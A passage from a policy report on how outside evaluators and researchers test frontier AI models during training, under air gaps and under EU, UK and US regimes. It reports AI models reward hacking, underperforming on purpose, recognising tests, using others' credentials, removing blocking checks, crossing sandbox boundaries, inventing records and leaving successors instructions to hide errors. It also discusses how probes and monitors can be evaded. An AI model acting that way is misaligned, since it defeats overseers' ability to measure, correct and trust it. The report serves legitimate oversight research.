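Detecting the rise from 5% to 8% after one round takes about 1,200 attempts. By round five, when the share has reached 36%, about 25 would be enough. Evaluators could therefore run a large set of short tasks, which take little compute, at every checkpoint and keep the long agent tasks for checkpoints where the short-task results have changed.

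Saved checkpoints also help evaluators find when a fault first appeared. If the last of 16 checkpoints has a fault of a kind that persists once it appears, an evaluator can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half of them, and repeat until the first faulty one is found, which takes four tests. Staff can then look at what changed in the training data or the scoring just before that checkpoint. Keeping 16 copies of a two-terabyte model takes 32 terabytes of storage, which costs very little compared with a frontier training run.

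### A procedure for an isolated run

No developer is known to test checkpoints from an air-gapped run with outside evaluators. The parts exist, and a developer could combine them like this:

1. The developer and the evaluators agree in advance on what will trigger a test. When the trigger occurs, the training software saves a checkpoint.
2. The training cluster calculates the checkpoint's hash, and the developer gives the hash to the evaluators.
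3. Staff copy the checkpoint to a separate test cluster inside the air gap.
4. The test cluster calculates the hash again. If the two differ, staff repeat the copy.
5. Evaluators on site run an agreed set of tests, then investigate anything unexpected.
6. The evaluators report to the people responsible for the run.
7. Those people decide whether training continues, changes or stops, and write down why.

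Deciding what should trigger a test needs the most thought. The amount of computing used is the easiest trigger to set in advance. For example, a test might follow each quarter of the planned total. A fixed schedule suits visiting evaluators better because they know when to come. METR designed its pilot risk report to be repeated periodically, not tied to public releases. But on a fixed schedule, evaluators can arrive when little has changed, such as after a pause in training.

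A jump in capability is closest to what evaluators care about, but it is the least reliable trigger for an outside test. The developer measures the jump with its own tests, so a weak test or a model that underperforms on purpose would delay the outside test too. A sensible rule would be to test at fixed amounts of training compute and add a test if capability scores or misalignment flags rise sharply. Another test should always come before staff start using the model internally, because a later test could come after harm has already happened.

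Moving the checkpoint is fast. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second:

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

A link running at half its rated speed would take just under an hour. To repeat a stretch of training, evaluators would need both the weights and the extra numbers that the training software keeps for each parameter. With three four-byte numbers per parameter in addition to the weights, a common arrangement, the full state is 14 terabytes and takes about three hours to copy.

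A data diode would suit this link well, because the evaluators query the model inside the test cluster and need only the checkpoint from the training cluster. If the diode let data flow only from the training cluster to the test cluster, malicious test code could damage the copy but couldn't reach the original. The test cluster also couldn't confirm over the link that the copy had arrived intact, so someone would have to manually compare the hashes and request another copy if they differed.

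Staff time limits how often evaluators can test checkpoints. If testing takes five working days and the report one more, the 27-minute copy accounts for about 1% of the total. A team the size of Apollo's, doing nothing else for four months, could complete about 14 such rounds. That is enough to test checkpoints from one run every week or so, but not from several runs at once, and it leaves no time to follow up a strange result.

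### Getting a fair result from an unfinished model

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is hard to test well. It may fail to follow instructions, use tools badly or stop halfway through a task, and a low score may reflect these problems more than a lack of ability. Researchers call drawing out what a model can do "elicitation".

Even finished models' scores depend heavily on the token budget and the harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's own cyber tests when its harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report results as a lower bound when scores are still improving.

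A mid-run score is even more likely to be a lower bound, because nobody has had time to learn what setup suits that version of the model. Evaluators could improve the estimate by briefly fine-tuning a copy to teach it the test format. This takes extra days and produces a slightly different model from the one in training.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but human review found that some successes came from reward hacking. Excluding them reduced the estimate to about six hours. Reward hacking could also create a false trend across checkpoints, because scores might rise as the model gets better at cheating rather than at the tasks. To tell the difference, evaluators would have to read a sample of transcripts at every checkpoint.

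OpenAI's playbook distinguishes between comparing models and finding the most a model can do, and checkpoint tests need to do both. For comparisons, the tasks, harness and budget should stay the same throughout the run, so that a change in score reflects a change in the model. To estimate what the model could do if it escaped or was stolen, evaluators should use the best setup they can build for that checkpoint.

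When models recognize a test, this distorts the results in ways that are hard to correct. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, which gave it a reason to underperform. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it knew it was in an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes another study, in which models that reasoned a lot about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would expect. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI considers such tests useful for ranking models.

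That is encouraging for checkpoint testing, which mostly involves ranking versions against one another. It helps less if test awareness rises during the run, because the test then measures something different at each checkpoint. Evaluators should track awareness alongside the behaviour they are testing, since a drop in bad behaviour is more convincing if awareness stayed level.

A checkpoint's test results may not hold for the finished model, because further training can remove faults or introduce new ones. A clean result partway through a run can therefore justify continuing to the next checkpoint, but not releasing the model. A bad result stays useful for longer, because evaluators can check every later version for the same fault.

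If the developer changes the training each time a test finds a fault, the model may end up passing those tests while still having the fault. The evaluators should therefore save some tests for the end of the run and keep their contents from the training team.

### Deciding whether the run continues

If lost time is the only concern, the developer should keep training while the evaluators test a checkpoint. A 60-day run with three five-day tests would take 75 days if training stopped for each test, a quarter longer. If training continues and each test has a 5% chance of forcing the developer back to the tested checkpoint, discarding five days of training, the expected loss is 3 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.75 days.

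Besides cost, developers have to consider that a model in RL may have tools and can do damage before the test is finished. They should stop the run at once if early results suggest that the model is trying to get out of its sandbox or evade its monitors, and they should wait for the full report before using the model internally. Developers can tolerate an occasional long stop, as OpenAI's August pause showed.

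OpenAI already tracks misalignment flags itself across the steps of RL and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It also gives AI "auditor agents" a lot of compute to search for ways a model might misbehave. The auditors change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

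OpenAI plans to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. It acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Auditor agents built on OpenAI's own models may also share the blind spots of the models they audit.

The November assessments will examine some of this evidence. METR will look for failures that the monitors missed, and Transluce will review the quality of the tests and see safety-case documents. But OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, and it does not appear to have promised to hold any run until an assessor reports its findings.

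Giving outsiders a veto over training would be a large step for a voluntary arrangement. As a smaller step, the developer could decide in advance which results would stop a run, and answer the evaluators in writing before continuing after such a result. Without preset thresholds, managers who have already spent heavily on a run will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### The argument over "employee-like access"

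In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' scopes were very narrow and only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report republished by WXPR. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches it, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that outsiders learn from employees what they are missing.

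The agreement is also narrower than METR wanted. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. An assessment of one run can cover only incidents from that run, but ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI the same week, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

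Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Both men have a dispute with the company, but they saw the negotiations or the earlier work firsthand, and Transluce's description of its access supports their main point.

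OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. The company told NPR, in a statement republished by WXPR, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also links the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety controls that six companies signed in September.

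The critics are right about the pledge, but the agreements are still substantial as tests of particular claims. Six people working for four months comes to about 100 person-weeks, more than three times the time METR put into its study of Anthropic's research speed. Apollo can also query checkpoints and see training rewards, which an employee with full access to Slack might never look at. The assessors mainly lack the freedom to follow a lead outside the agreed models, periods and people. They could easily miss a fault that began in an earlier run or that only one engineer had noticed.

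OpenAI does not train behind an air gap, but it currently does not give its assessors access to Slack messages or conversations with staff, for reasons of confidentiality. Neither requires a connection to the training cluster, so an air-gapped developer could provide both.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first phase with a second assessment of about eight weeks, though whether it will happen should become clearer in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Outsiders could then see how OpenAI responds to a bad result when deciding on a release, but not when deciding earlier whether to continue a training run.

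## Interpretability research by outsiders

Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes interpretability research as the attempt to understand precisely how neural networks process information and why they produce particular outputs. Researchers work mainly with a model's activations. While most outside evaluators want to know whether a model does something dangerous, interpretability researchers want to know what causes the behaviour, and finding out can take hundreds of small experiments.

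### Reading a model and altering it

Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, said on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that language models are more like something grown than a written program. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model performs well, but nobody can then look up how it does so. Researchers therefore borrow methods from biology. They watch which parts of a model become active in different situations, guess what one part does, then turn it off and see whether the behaviour stops. By looking inside models, Ameisen's team found that what a model will write several tokens later is often already settled, even though it writes one token at a time.

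A single activation usually means little, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that describes the activations using a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally each feature matches a concept that a person would recognise. In 2024 OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 and found features for price increases and human flaws, among others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts*. Many features were hard to understand, and OpenAI thought a complete list might need billions or trillions of them. OpenAI published its paper, its code and a tool for browsing the features, but it did not release GPT-4's weights, so outsiders could not turn off a feature in GPT-4 to check that it did what its label suggested.

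Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a method for studying a model by altering it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), researchers pick out components that may have helped to produce an answer and remove them one at a time. If the answer stays the same without a component, they conclude that the component was not involved. That conclusion can be wrong when two components can each do the same job, because the answer stays the same if only one is removed. The researchers would have to remove both to detect their involvement.

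Suppose a model has 10,000 components and each test takes one second. Removing the components one at a time takes under three hours, but testing all of the roughly 50 million pairs would take 19 months. In practice, a researcher uses the first results to guess which few pairs matter, tests those, and guesses again. Because each round of tests depends on the previous results, a full list of tests can't be approved in advance.

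### Why the work has to run beside the model

Consider a large model with 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers for every token, at two bytes a number:

100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes per token

A million tokens of text, about seven or eight novels, take up about four megabytes but produce 3.3 terabytes of activations. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up only two terabytes at the same precision.

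A researcher on site does not need to store the activations, because anyone with the text and the weights can recompute them. The researcher saves only the text and the result, such as a probe for one layer, which is a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. A researcher elsewhere would have to receive the activations. A model that reads 10,000 tokens a second produces 3.3 terabytes of them in 100 seconds, but sending them over a connection of one gigabit a second takes more than seven hours.

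Sparse autoencoders need far more text. A billion tokens would produce 33 terabytes of activations from one layer. Staff could carry that much through an air gap on a few drives, and the delay might be acceptable for a planned study of one layer. But a thief could reconstruct weights from the exported activations, as with the enclave interfaces described earlier. The activations would also immediately reveal the model's width, which is the number of activations in a layer. Charnock and colleagues note that even with much shallower access, an evaluator can sometimes work out a model's width from output probabilities.

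Researchers can't use drives of stored activations to test changes to a model. If they change some activations in layer 40 of a 100-layer model, they have to recompute layers 41 to 100 to see the effect. They can use stored activations to find a pattern that accompanies lying, but to test whether the pattern causes the lie, they must suppress it and run the model again, which requires the weights.

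### What researchers have asked for

Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) is the usual starting point on what access researchers need. They classified the ways of accessing a model, counted how often published safety research had relied on each, and interviewed AI researchers. They found that insufficient access often limited research, but that the access needed varied greatly between fields. They recommended research APIs that would give each group only the access its work required.

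Granting only the minimum access a project needs suits a researcher who wants to control sampling or fine-tune a model. It is harder to apply to interpretability, where even the minimum is deep access and the researcher may not know which layer matters until weeks into the project. A research API could still serve interpretability researchers if it offered the same operations as the enclave interface that Pour Demain tested.

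More recent work is mostly about what evaluators need. The taxonomy that Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026 draws on company practice, existing standards and earlier research. It adds a requirement for lasting access to the same model after a newer one has replaced it, which matters a lot to academics because nobody else can repeat their work without it. Later that year, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended that evaluators inside a company have the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. That would meet most of an interpretability researcher's needs, but only for the few people a developer takes in.

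### Remote experiments on open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project based at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers remote access to the internals of large open-weight models. NDIF keeps the models running on shared computers, and many people can use the same copy of a model, so a small group does not need to own the processors. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, marking which activations to read or change. NDIF then runs the experiment inside the model and returns the requested values.

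NDIF sends the experiment to the model, so the large activations don't have to be sent to the researcher. This is also fast, because the weights are public and nobody has to approve the code to protect them or check the results for secrets. NDIF's users would not be affected if every frontier developer built an air gap, because they never had access to the closed models.

A developer could install similar software on a test cluster inside an air gap and let visitors use it from terminals in the same building. The visitors would still be able to try something and quickly see the result, but their colleagues at home would not.

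### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Goodfire's researchers are the clearest case of outsiders studying the internals of a closed frontier model from within the company developing it. Under an agreement with OpenAI of 16 November 2026, they will use Goodfire's own platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that the work centres on "model forensics". Goodfire will have access to internal signals from training and will examine the model's internal computation for problems that conventional monitoring may have missed.

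Goodfire's access terms are the vaguest of the four assessors', as Mother Jones points out. Its announcement promises "deep access" to models and systems without defining it. The phrase doesn't make clear whether Goodfire's staff may alter any checkpoint they like or choose which training runs to study.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) suggests what the company might contribute. It describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Such probes take little compute. A simple probe on one layer of the model in the earlier example needs about 16,000 multiplications per token, while running a very large model needs many billions. Monitoring by a second language model takes far more compute than a probe.

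The word "know" in the title overstates what a probe can establish. A probe shows that the activations contain information correlated with cheating, but researchers would need to alter the model to learn what role that information plays. If OpenAI penalised the model during training whenever the probe fired, the model might learn to cheat without triggering it. A probe intended for monitoring should therefore not be used in the reward.

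Goodfire's independence is a larger problem. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though Goodfire also plans to publish as the work progresses. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. IT之家 adds that an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working together in some other way, and that Goodfire's managers thought their company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

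Goodfire hopes to sell to every developer, which gives it some reason to protect its reputation for accuracy, and Anthropic's investment in it is small. But OpenAI is both the subject of Goodfire's work and the main audience for it, and once sought to acquire the company. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, though its presence gives the public little additional assurance that they are safe.

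The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had roughly the opposite strengths. METR and Redwood's researchers were independent of OpenAI and published their findings, but they had six days on site and could not query the model involved, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or incomplete. With Goodfire's kind of access, they could have run the attacking agents' transcripts through the model again and looked for what drove the decision. Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose announced subject is model internals. OpenAI could get more credible results by giving the same tools to an assessor whose main audience is the public.

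### Anthropic's data pilot

In August 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside teams received aggregate answers about roughly 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Such answers are useful for studying how people use a model, and the pilot shows that a developer can answer some research questions without handing over private data.

The pilot involved usage data, so it does not show that outsiders could study a model's internals in the same way. An aggregate answer also gives a researcher little to follow up. If a model did something strange in one conversation in 10,000, about 25 of the 250,000 would contain it. A count of 25 would only show that the behaviour occurred, and an interpretability researcher would want to read those conversations, run them through the model and change activations until the behaviour disappeared.

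| | Remote work on open models | Goodfire at OpenAI | Anthropic's data pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders study | Internals of released models | Internals of OpenAI's models during training | Aggregate facts about conversations |
| Can they alter the model? | Yes | Probably, but the terms are vague | No |
| Who could repeat the work | Anyone who can get the weights | Only people OpenAI admits | Only people Anthropic admits |
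| Effect of an air gap around training | None | Researchers must work on the isolated side | Little, because the conversations come from a product that runs online |

### What an air gap would add for a university group

Goodfire can send full-time staff to wherever the model is. A university group would find this much harder, mainly because its researchers are students.

Suppose a doctoral project needs 400 experiments and the student can run 20 a day. If the student can use the model remotely, the work takes 20 days, which can be fitted around classes. If the model is behind an air gap in another state and teaching leaves time for only one three-day visit a month, the same work takes seven months. The student will also have most of their good ideas between visits, when they can't test them.

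Vetting would also take time. Recruits at the Huawei centre in Banbury typically waited six months for clearance, which is an eighth of a four-year doctorate and half of a one-year master's degree. A developer's own background check would probably be quicker than a government clearance, but a supervisor could not plan a project around a student who might fail it.

Nationality could exclude some students. Governments usually reserve high-level security clearances for their own citizens, and many computer science doctoral students at American universities come from abroad. US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States as an export to that person's country. If the government placed model weights under such controls, a professor might have to consider nationality when choosing a team.

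Cooling-off periods would burden students more than established researchers. Charnock and colleagues list them among the ways to stop assessors from taking secrets to a competitor, and OpenAI has included them in its protocols for embedded assessments. A professor with a permanent post may lose nothing by promising not to work for another developer for a year, but other developers are among the most likely employers for a student about to graduate in interpretability. Universities could reduce the problem by sending postdoctoral researchers, although students would then miss the training.

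Other scientists would also find it hard to check the results. A second group would need its own clearance, travel and permission from the developer to enter. The developer would also need to keep the old checkpoint and a working copy of the software that ran it. Storage is cheap, but processors running a retired model for academics would be unavailable for other work. A journal's reviewers could inspect the code and graphs but could not rerun anything.

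An embedded research team could remove part of this burden. Academics could develop an experiment at their own institutions and send it to a team member inside the air gap, who would run it the same day, notice what went wrong and try an obvious variation. The reports would still need a release review, but a university would not have to get every student cleared. Developers could also copy older models out of the air gap for academic study after withdrawing them from sale. These copies would be less attractive targets than the newest model, but someone could still misuse them, and their design might resemble that of their successors.

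### Can open models stand in?

Developers could reply that academics do not need closed models because they can study open-weight ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. A doctoral project lasts much longer, so by the time a student finishes studying a capability that first appeared in a closed model, open models will probably have had it for years.

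An evaluator who has 20 business days before a release can't wait four months for a comparable open model. The delay may also be longer than four months, because companies use their models internally before releasing them. If the estimate is measured from release and a company had already used the model internally for three months, outsiders would get a comparable open model seven months after the risk began.

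A lag in capability also doesn't measure how similar two models are internally. Two models can get the same score on a mathematics test after training on different data with different rewards. How well an open model can substitute for a closed one therefore depends on the research question.

| Research question | Does work on an open model carry over? |
|---|---|
| Does a method for reading activations work? | Largely, though someone should test it again on the closed model |
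| Do language models in general plan ahead or share concepts between tasks? | Probably, if unrelated open models all do it |
| Can a model of this ability recognise a test? | Partly, since training affects it as well as ability |
| Does a particular closed model hide its reasons? | No |
| Which part of its training caused a fault? | No |

Of the results of research on open models, methods carry over best to closed ones. A researcher can build a probe for reward hacking on an open model, publish the procedure and let other groups look for mistakes. The probe itself will not work on another model, which may have a different number of activations in each layer. Even if the number is the same, the activations will mean different things. Someone has to fit the probe again on the closed model and check that it works there.

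This suggests that open models are useful even when a developer has an air gap. If the student in the earlier example did 350 of the 400 experiments on an open model and only the last 50 on the closed one, a single three-day visit would be enough. The student would still need that visit to make any claim about the closed model.

The reply fails for questions about one model's training. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its models' weights and the data and code behind them, described in September 2026 how Goodfire had used its materials to study preference training, a stage in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in ability. Other researchers can check this work because the materials are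 public.

Most open-weight developers release much less than Ai2. With the weights alone, Goodfire could have found where in the model the behaviour arose, but not which training examples caused it. Even with complete openness, the findings would concern only Ai2's training. During OpenAI's training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors. To find out why, an outsider would need the data and rewards OpenAI used, and checkpoints from before and after the change.

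## Government testing and the right to inspect

METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire all work inside developers by agreement, and a developer that moved its training behind an air gap could end those agreements. The European Commission can demand access by law. The UK's AISI and the US CAISI cannot, but they have much more experience testing unreleased models.

| | European Commission | UK AISI | US CAISI |
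|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | The EU's AI Act | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| What it may demand | Access up to an employee's level, including the weights | Nothing | Nothing |
| When it tests | When it has legal grounds | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| What it could do at an isolated US site | Order the developer to give access, but not force its way in | Visit, if the developer and the US government agree | Visit, if the developer agrees |

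### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A single provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, gives the Commission's AI Office the power to test a model. If the provider, the company behind the model, has supplied insufficient information, the office may evaluate the model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations. It may also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the separate power to demand information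 the foundation of enforcement. An air gap would hardly affect that power, because staff can carry documents out.

To test a model, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, which under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

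The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what access can include. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". METR's team at Anthropic has nearly an employee's access but cannot see the model's architecture, so the Commission could in principle demand more than METR gets. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, though, so a check on one safety filter would hardly justify a demand for the weights.

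The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a provider could not comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful. It can make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the provider from learning the test questions, but at an isolated site it would remove one of the main controls against a dishonest visitor. A third party could instead hold the logs under seal and open them only if there were evidence of theft.

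If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider being evaluated, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The rule does not exclude evaluators such as METR, which has worked under agreements with several developers, but extensive experience inside AI companies may make them look less independent.

### What the Code of Practice offers evaluators

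The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, covers independent evaluators whom the developer itself brings in. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the English text, in which signatories promise evaluators "adequate access to the model". This includes, "as appropriate", access to its activations, gradients, output scores and chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. The Code does not specify which of these a particular test needs. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". That standard depends partly on what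 developers do, so if most of them isolated their models and reduced access, they could argue that the state of the art had changed.

For models already on the market, signatories may provide access through "an API, on-premise access (including transport), access via Signatory-provided hardware" or by publishing the weights. On-site testing is therefore accepted, and "including transport" seems to mean that the developer should help evaluators get to the site.

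Under the Code's security requirements, signatories should also admit only required personnel to data centres, check the backgrounds of contractors who could access unreleased weights, and limit how much data can leave through an interface. The listed measures do not include an air gap, so a developer could not claim that the Code required it to disconnect.

An isolated developer might avoid outside testing through one of the Code's exceptions. Under the Code, a signatory does not need an independent evaluator if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified one. If the developer offered a desk at a remote data centre after six months of vetting, few evaluators would apply, and the developer could report that it had found nobody. It would then have to treat the lack of outside testing as added uncertainty when deciding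 whether the model's risks were acceptable, but it would make that decision itself. The AI Office should therefore check whether a competent evaluator could realistically have accepted the terms.

### Could a developer reply that no remote interface exists?

Customers already use most closed models on sale in Europe through a remote interface. The reply would matter for anything the developer kept behind the air gap, such as earlier checkpoints, a version without refusal training, or the tools for recording activations.

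Even then, the lack of an interface would not justify refusing an evaluation, because Article 92 is not limited to APIs. Under the implementing regulation, the provider must ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". An air gap that keeps evaluators out is such a constraint, so the provider would have to give them access another way. It could copy the model to a connected server, install an enclave that runs the Commission's tests, or admit inspectors to a room on site.

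The provider would have a good argument against connecting the isolated cluster itself, because the access has to be appropriate and a new remote link could expose every model on the cluster. That argument would be persuasive if the provider offered a well-equipped room instead, but weak if it offered no alternative.

It is less clear whether the Commission could insist on a visit. The regulation lists "internal access" and access to the hosting infrastructure, which could include a visit, but neither it nor Article 92 mentions entering a provider's premises. No frontier developer is known to train behind an air gap, so there is no precedent.

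The Commission has more leverage over sales. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. A developer that wanted European customers would therefore have good reason to admit the inspectors.

This leverage is much weaker for a model that the developer never plans to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The developer could therefore argue that the Act does not yet apply, which is a better defence than the missing interface. The Commission could reply that companies must manage the risks of their most capable models throughout development, as the Code's signatories accept. The outcome is uncertain, and in-house models would be the hardest for outsiders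 to examine by any other means.

### Testing by invitation in the UK

UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it tests unreleased models only when developers agree. It has nevertheless hired leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter attributed this to active headhunting, fast recruitment and unusually high government pay. They urged the Commission to recruit the same way and to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Without such hiring, the Commission could have few experts to send to an isolated site, even if it won the right to inspect it.

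AISI described its procedure in 2024, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It planned three tiers of testing:

- **Light.** Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report.
- **Standard.** If the automated tests suggest a relevant increase in dangerous capabilities, staff spend one to two weeks on tailored tests and some expert red-teaming.
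- **Elevated.** After a large jump or a worrying result, experts attack the model for several weeks. They may also study whether people do dangerous tasks better with its help.

A model that needed all three tiers would take well over a month to test. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was enough for some automated tests but not for the full procedure.

Besides prompting a model, AISI staff fine-tune it, adjust how it samples words and build software around it to find out how much it can do. AISI has also had access to developers' safety filters, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot on a closed model by AISI or anyone else.

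The automated tests would be the easiest to run at an isolated site. AISI built them on Inspect, its own open-source software, which a developer could examine and install on the isolated network well before a test. Staff would then need to carry in only the test questions and any new code. Red-teamers would have to travel to the site, and AISI would have no legal right to send them in if the developer or the host government refused.

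### American agreements and classified testing

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time.

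By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

CAISI's announcement also says that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) goes further, reporting that the models "will be tested in classified environments". CAISI's wording establishes only that the agreements provide for such tests, not whether any have taken place or whether the government would take a copy of the model into its own building.

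That second question matters for air gaps because governments keep classified computers off the public internet. An evaluator cannot send secret questions to a company's ordinary API. Someone has to bring the model to a classified computer, or bring the questions to a secure room at the developer's site. Because classified testing already involves an isolated network, the US government is probably better prepared than any other outsider to test an air-gapped American model. If the government took a copy away, someone would have to guard another full set of weights, though a classified facility might protect them as well as the developer could.

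CAISI is also looking for ways to test a model without either side revealing its data. It began working on this in March 2026 with OpenMined, which ran the 2024 enclave trial, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). An enclave at the developer's site could let CAISI test a model with secret questions while the weights stay on site. But the intelligence agencies that supplied the questions would have to trust hardware in a company's building, and they might refuse.

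CAISI could not force an isolated developer to take part in testing. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the centre still had no permanent legal standing. Lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it, but Congress had passed none.

### Secret knowledge and secret results

Governments can do some tests better than private evaluators. They have secure buildings and some staff who already hold security clearances. They also have information about potential attackers that no private evaluator has. AISI wrote that detailed work on how AI could cause harm often requires "highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and about threat actors".

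For example, an intelligence agency might know that a terrorist group has obtained the ingredients for a chemical weapon but keeps failing at one step. Government testers could focus on whether a model would help with that step. A private evaluator without this intelligence would have to spread its time across the whole process, and might report that the model is only slightly helpful overall.

The disadvantage is that the public can't check the results. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a framework for voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not release the document, the metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September,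 according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

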